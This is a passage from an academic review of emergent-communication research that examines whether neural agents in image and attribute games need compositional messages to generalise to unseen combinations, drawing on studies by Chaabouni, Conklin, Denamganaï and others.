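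There is also a mathematical reason why giving each factor its own number should matter little to an agent. The argument assumes that the agent's first layer takes weighted sums of the visual features, and that its starting weights come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Rotating the features then has the same effect as rotating the weights the other way, and the rotated weights are just as likely a starting point. Under plain gradient descent, two agents whose features and starting weights differ only by the same rotation learn in exactly the same way. An agent with perfectly disentangled features would therefore develop, on average, the same language as one with a rotated mixture of them, although the two sets of features could have MIG scores of 1 and 0. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because popular training methods adjust the step size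 for each weight separately.

A weaker vision-first claim still holds, which is that training can find a factor only if it is easy enough to extract. Uselis and colleagues argue that a network needs a separate direction for each concept to handle new combinations perfectly. A direction can combine many numbers in the representation, so a representation that mixes the concepts by rotation still qualifies. But this kind of separation is not sufficient for naming. The agents of Ohmer and colleagues could have read all three attributes but mostly named one or two.

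The evidence for the communication-first account is weaker. Games do change vision networks. In the 2018 pixel games, changing only the number of distractors altered which factors a probe could read. But games strengthen whatever helps the receiver, which can be colour alone. Even in Kaszyński's games, only 20% of runs produced compositional messages when receivers were not periodically replaced with untrained ones. The clearest gain in readability, in Xu and colleagues' experiment, arose in the receiver of a reconstruction game, where every factor affects the picture it has to redraw. For discrimination games, the missing test is to train Denamganaï and colleagues' network on the same pairs of pictures without messages and see whether its factors separate just as well.

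## Whether agents need compositional messages to describe new combinations

Researchers often treat success with held-out combinations as evidence of a compositional code. Suppose two agents have seen blue spheres and red boxes but never a blue box, and the receiver still identifies a blue box from the sender's message. A holistic code would have no agreed name for a blue box. According to this argument, the agents must therefore have combined a part that means "blue" with a part that means "box". Kottur and colleagues reasoned roughly this way in 2017. *Math Takes Two* (2026), a benchmark in which agents communicate about arrays of objects using eight symbols, also scores them directly on tasks that require new combinations.

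The inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that the new object differs enough from familiar ones that the agents cannot succeed using only what they know about those. The second is that success requires a message that conveys both colour and shape. The third is that only a message with a separate part for each factor can do this for an unseen object. Earlier experiments cast doubt on the first two. Xu and colleagues held out combinations at random, which left close neighbours of nearly every test image in the training set. In the obverter's held-out test, comparing colours alone would have given at least 90% accuracy. The best evidence on the third assumption comes from attribute vectors.

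### Large worlds and entangled codes

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a reconstruction game in which objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 values. The agents trained on 90% of the combinations and were tested on the rest. The researchers considered only pairs that reached 99.9% accuracy in training.

Accuracy on new combinations depended mostly on the number of possible objects, with a correlation of 0.86. With two attributes of ten values each, agents got no new combination right. With two attributes of 100 values each, they got more than 90% right. Larger worlds also provide more training examples, so the researchers ran another test with 10,000 objects in every condition, drawn from worlds of different sizes:

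| Values per attribute | Share of possible objects included | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 92.7% |
| 140 | 51% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 25% | 22.8% |

Agents evidently need to see each value alongside many others. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from failures in small worlds such as Kottur's, which had 64 objects. The warning also applies to many image games, including those with 16 or 40 combinations of colour and shape.

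They then looked for a relationship between generalisation and three compositionality scores: topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. They tested 141 settings separately and found a significant correlation with at least one score in only four, about as many as chance would produce. But most settings had at most ten runs, so a correlation had to be about 0.8 to count as significant, and the tests could easily have missed a moderate one.

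Individual languages provide more convincing evidence. In one setting, messages had three symbols and objects had two attributes with 100 values each. Languages that conveyed more than 98% of new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

Chaabouni and colleagues examined two of these languages, both of which agents used with more than 99% accuracy on new combinations. They kept the symbol in one position and shuffled the others between messages. The table shows how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

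| Position kept | More regular language: first attribute | Second attribute | Entangled language: first attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Second | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Third | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |

In the more regular language, the third symbol mostly conveys the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly conveys the second. The first symbol resolves the remaining ambiguities. In the entangled language, which scores 0.05 for positional disentanglement, no symbol conveys much on its own.

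But the entangled language is not holistic either, because each symbol seems to narrow down both attributes at once. According to the mutual information that Chaabouni and colleagues report, each position supplies 37 to 47% of the information needed to identify either attribute. If the messages were arbitrary names, each position would still appear to supply roughly 12%, because the number of messages is limited.

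A code can mix the attributes even more thoroughly and still cover every new object. An extreme example is the earlier code whose two symbols give the sum and difference of the colour and shape numbers. If the numbers wrap around after 24, a single symbol carries no information about colour or shape, and positional disentanglement is 0. Yet anyone who knows the rule can decode a colour–shape pair they have never seen. Generalisation therefore requires a rule that extends to new objects, but not one that gives colour and shape separate symbols.

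Inferring generalisation from compositionality looks safer than the reverse. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% achieved more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. The figure was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that positional structure is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation. But these percentages combine worlds of all sizes, and the 11% may partly reflect world size. Topographic similarity tends to be higher when few messages are possible, which is more common in small worlds, where agents seldom generalise.

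### New receivers for an existing language

Compositionality mattered more when the receiver was new. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders from pairs that were at least 80% accurate on new combinations, froze them, and trained new receivers on their messages. In the setting with three-symbol messages, the correlations with positional disentanglement were:

| New receiver | Speed of learning | Accuracy on new combinations |
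|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same design, a tenth as many hidden units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Different design, without recurrence | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The other two scores gave similar results. The correlations were usually positive with other vocabulary sizes and message lengths too, but most disappeared when messages had 12 symbols from a vocabulary of 50.

Compositional languages thus helped new receivers with new combinations, although compositionality scores had hardly predicted how well the original receivers would do. The scores may have been poor predictors because the original agents had learned together, so a sender could settle on an irregular code that happened to suit its partner. Accuracy on new combinations would then depend on the pair of agents as well as on the language. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*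 (2026) still cites both the lack of correlation with generalisation and the advantage for new learners.

### Conklin's reply

Conklin disputes the conclusion that these languages are not compositional, arguing that agents with arbitrary messages would have no reliable way to describe thousands of unseen objects. On this view, the usual scores are low because the languages have synonyms, ambiguous symbols and flexible word order, not because they lack structure.

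In experiments that Conklin first published with Kenny Smith in 2023, agents used messages of up to six letters to describe 15,625 combinations of a subject, a verb and an object. Conklin tested the agents on combinations held out at random, and on others chosen to differ as much as possible from the training set. Variation, the average of the four measures described earlier, is 0.03 for a perfectly regular code and 0.99 for a random one.

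| Hidden units in each agent | Random test | Harder test | Variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Conklin also followed the languages during training. Early on, the more regular languages did much better on the harder test, but this relationship later faded. Conklin argues that a language must become regular enough to extend to new meanings, but that further regularity then makes little difference. This could explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who examined only fully trained agents, found almost no correlation.

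Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Conklin treats generalisation as the sign of compositionality, so no language that generalises could count as non-compositional. By this standard the sum-and-difference code is compositional, even though it would score 1 on all four measures of variation, like a random code. Conklin's stronger reply is that the agents' languages were far from random. Even in the small-network run with the freest word order, verbs tended to come first, subjects in the middle and objects last.

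Conklin's agents received only attribute vectors, so these experiments do not show whether regularity predicts generalisation in the same way for images. The 2025 reconstruction study with frozen visual features applied the four measures to images and criticised them, but it did not test Conklin's claim about training. Images also make variation harder to interpret. Two messages for "red box" could be synonyms, or one could describe a box on the left and the other a box on the right.

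### Which pictures to hold out

Success with held-out pictures also depends on which pictures the researchers hold out, as Denamganaï and Walker found in 2020 with pictures of hearts. In the simplest version of their game, the receiver chose among 64 candidates in the test. The hearts differed only in horizontal and vertical position, with eight values each, which made a grid of 64 pictures. The researchers marked four values on each axis and held out the 16 pictures in which both values were marked.

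If the marked values alternate with unmarked ones, every held-out heart is one step from a heart in the training set. A sender whose messages change gradually with position can then interpolate, without a separate word for each row and column. If the marked values are instead the first four on each axis, the held-out hearts fill a quarter of the grid. Only seven of the 16 are then one step from a training heart, and the one in the corner of the grid is four steps away. Attribute vectors contain no such steps, and with them the choice of split made no significant difference.

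The two splits also differed in how message length was related to accuracy. In a version with orientation as a third factor, accuracy on held-out pictures rose with the maximum message length when the marked values alternated (correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 for two vocabulary sizes). When the first four values were marked, the correlations were −0.23 and 0.26, neither significant. In that split, the sender's messages also had lower topographic similarity for held-out pictures than for training pictures, a drop that was typically absent in the alternating split.

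Denamganaï and Walker found almost no overall relationship between topographic similarity in training and accuracy on held-out pictures (a correlation of 0.14). The separate results are more varied:

| Factors that vary | Marked values alternate | First values marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.50 |

Only the 0.81 is statistically significant, and each figure comes from just ten pairs of agents. Still, topographic similarity plausibly helps most in that condition, because interpolating between neighbouring positions works best when neighbouring pictures have similar messages. That would not show that it predicts success well with more distant combinations.

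The effect of batch size, which was clearer for attribute vectors than for pictures, is also hard to interpret. Denamganaï and Walker tested small batches because they resemble the bottleneck in iterated learning, where each learner sees only a fraction of the language. But they gave every pair of agents 480,000 training examples, so a batch of eight allowed 60,000 updates, while a batch of 64 would allow 7,500. Small batches may have raised topographic similarity partly by giving the agents more updates.

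### Photographs with a thousand candidates

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, used two large collections of photographs instead of small artificial worlds. ImageNet has 1.4 million photographs of many kinds of object, and CelebA has 200,000 photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair. The agents received features from a frozen network that had learned from ImageNet without labels. Messages had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages, and the receiver chose among up to 1,024 candidates.

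Agents trained on ImageNet were less accurate when the test had more candidates, especially if they had trained with few. When they chose among 16 candidates, they were over 99.7% accurate regardless of how many they had trained with. With 1,024 candidates in the test, accuracy was 87% for agents trained with 64 candidates, 93% for those trained with 256, and 96% for those trained with 1,024.

For the faces, the researchers also froze the senders and trained new receivers on four tasks: a harder discrimination game, naming the person in the photograph, predicting the labelled attributes and redrawing the image. They call performance on such tasks "ease and transfer learning". The table shows results for the first two tasks, and its last column gives topographic similarity measured against the labelled attributes.

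| Candidates in training | Original pair, new photographs | New receiver, discrimination | New receiver, identity | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 56.3% | 15.5% | 0.14 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 23.1% | 0.12 |
| 256 | 85.0% | 76.6% | 33.7% | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 83.6% | 44.0% | 0.13 |

Generalisation correlated with performance on the new tasks at more than 0.90, but had no significant correlation with topographic similarity. *Emergent Communication* (2022), a study of overfitting in signalling games, likewise found that better generalisation on photographs was not associated with higher topographic similarity. This held whether it compared the photographs by visual features or by CelebA's attributes.

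Chaabouni and colleagues offer three explanations. The messages may be compositional over features that nobody labelled, such as the shape of a forehead. The distances and the correlation used in topographic similarity may not suit photographs. Or the agents may use many synonyms, since they have so many messages available. This last explanation is close to Conklin's. The experiment does not distinguish between the three.

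These tests also used new photographs, but those may still show combinations of attributes that the agents saw in training. *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023) separates several levels of generalisation. The easiest level presents new problems with familiar combinations of rules. A harder level combines familiar rules in new ways, and an even harder one applies a rule to an attribute it was never paired with in training. A new photograph of a smiling blond person is closest to the easiest level if training included many other photographs of smiling blond people.

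Ease and transfer learning measures how much useful information the messages contain, whatever their structure. Training with more candidates probably makes the sender include more detail, which would help both the original receiver and a new one. A holistic code that names each narrow type of face could benefit in the same way. Pretrained vision can also make a language easy to learn. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), networks of different designs developed a shared code that partly extended to unseen categories, and a newcomer learned it easily. If the newcomer already distinguishes much the same categories, it mainly has to learn which message goes with which category.

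Agents with similarly high accuracy on new photographs can also have very different languages. When Chaabouni and colleagues took agents trained on ImageNet and tested them on faces, average accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs of agents that differed by only 0.23 percentage points on ImageNet scored 28% and 68% on faces.

### How holistic names can cover new pictures

Dessì and colleagues provide the clearest case of generalisation without compositional messages. Their agents sent a single symbol, which has no parts, yet could communicate about photographs from categories they had not seen in training. The vision network makes this possible by placing a new picture in the same region of its representation space as familiar ones. The sender uses the symbol for that region, and the receiver looks for a candidate there.

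The same process can let agents succeed on a held-out combination. Suppose a world has four colours and four shapes (box, sphere, cylinder and capsule), every familiar object has its own arbitrary name, and the blue box is new. The blue box looks most like a blue cylinder to the sender's vision network, so the sender uses the blue cylinder's name. The receiver picks the candidate that shares the most factors with a blue cylinder, and guesses if there is a tie.

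If the sender describes a blue box with the message for a blue cylinder, the receiver can still often pick the box over a single distractor chosen at random from the other 15 objects. It picks the box in the nine cases where the distractor is neither blue nor a cylinder. In five cases the distractor, like the box, shares one factor with a blue cylinder, and the receiver has to guess. It is certain to be wrong only when the distractor is the blue cylinder. Its expected accuracy is therefore (9 + 2.5)/15, or 77%.

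If all 16 objects are candidates, accuracy falls to zero, because the receiver always picks the blue cylinder. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* notes that a discrimination game with every possible object as a candidate is equivalent to a reconstruction game. Asking the receiver to report both factors would also reveal the error. When Korbak and colleagues did this, agents trained only on the full game usually got one factor of a held-out object right but almost never both. This is the pattern we would expect if the sender had used the name of a similar object.

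A stricter discrimination test would hold out pictures very different from any in training, vary the viewpoint, and always include distractors that share the target's colour or its shape. To succeed consistently, the receiver would have to get both colour and shape from the message, though not necessarily from separate symbols.
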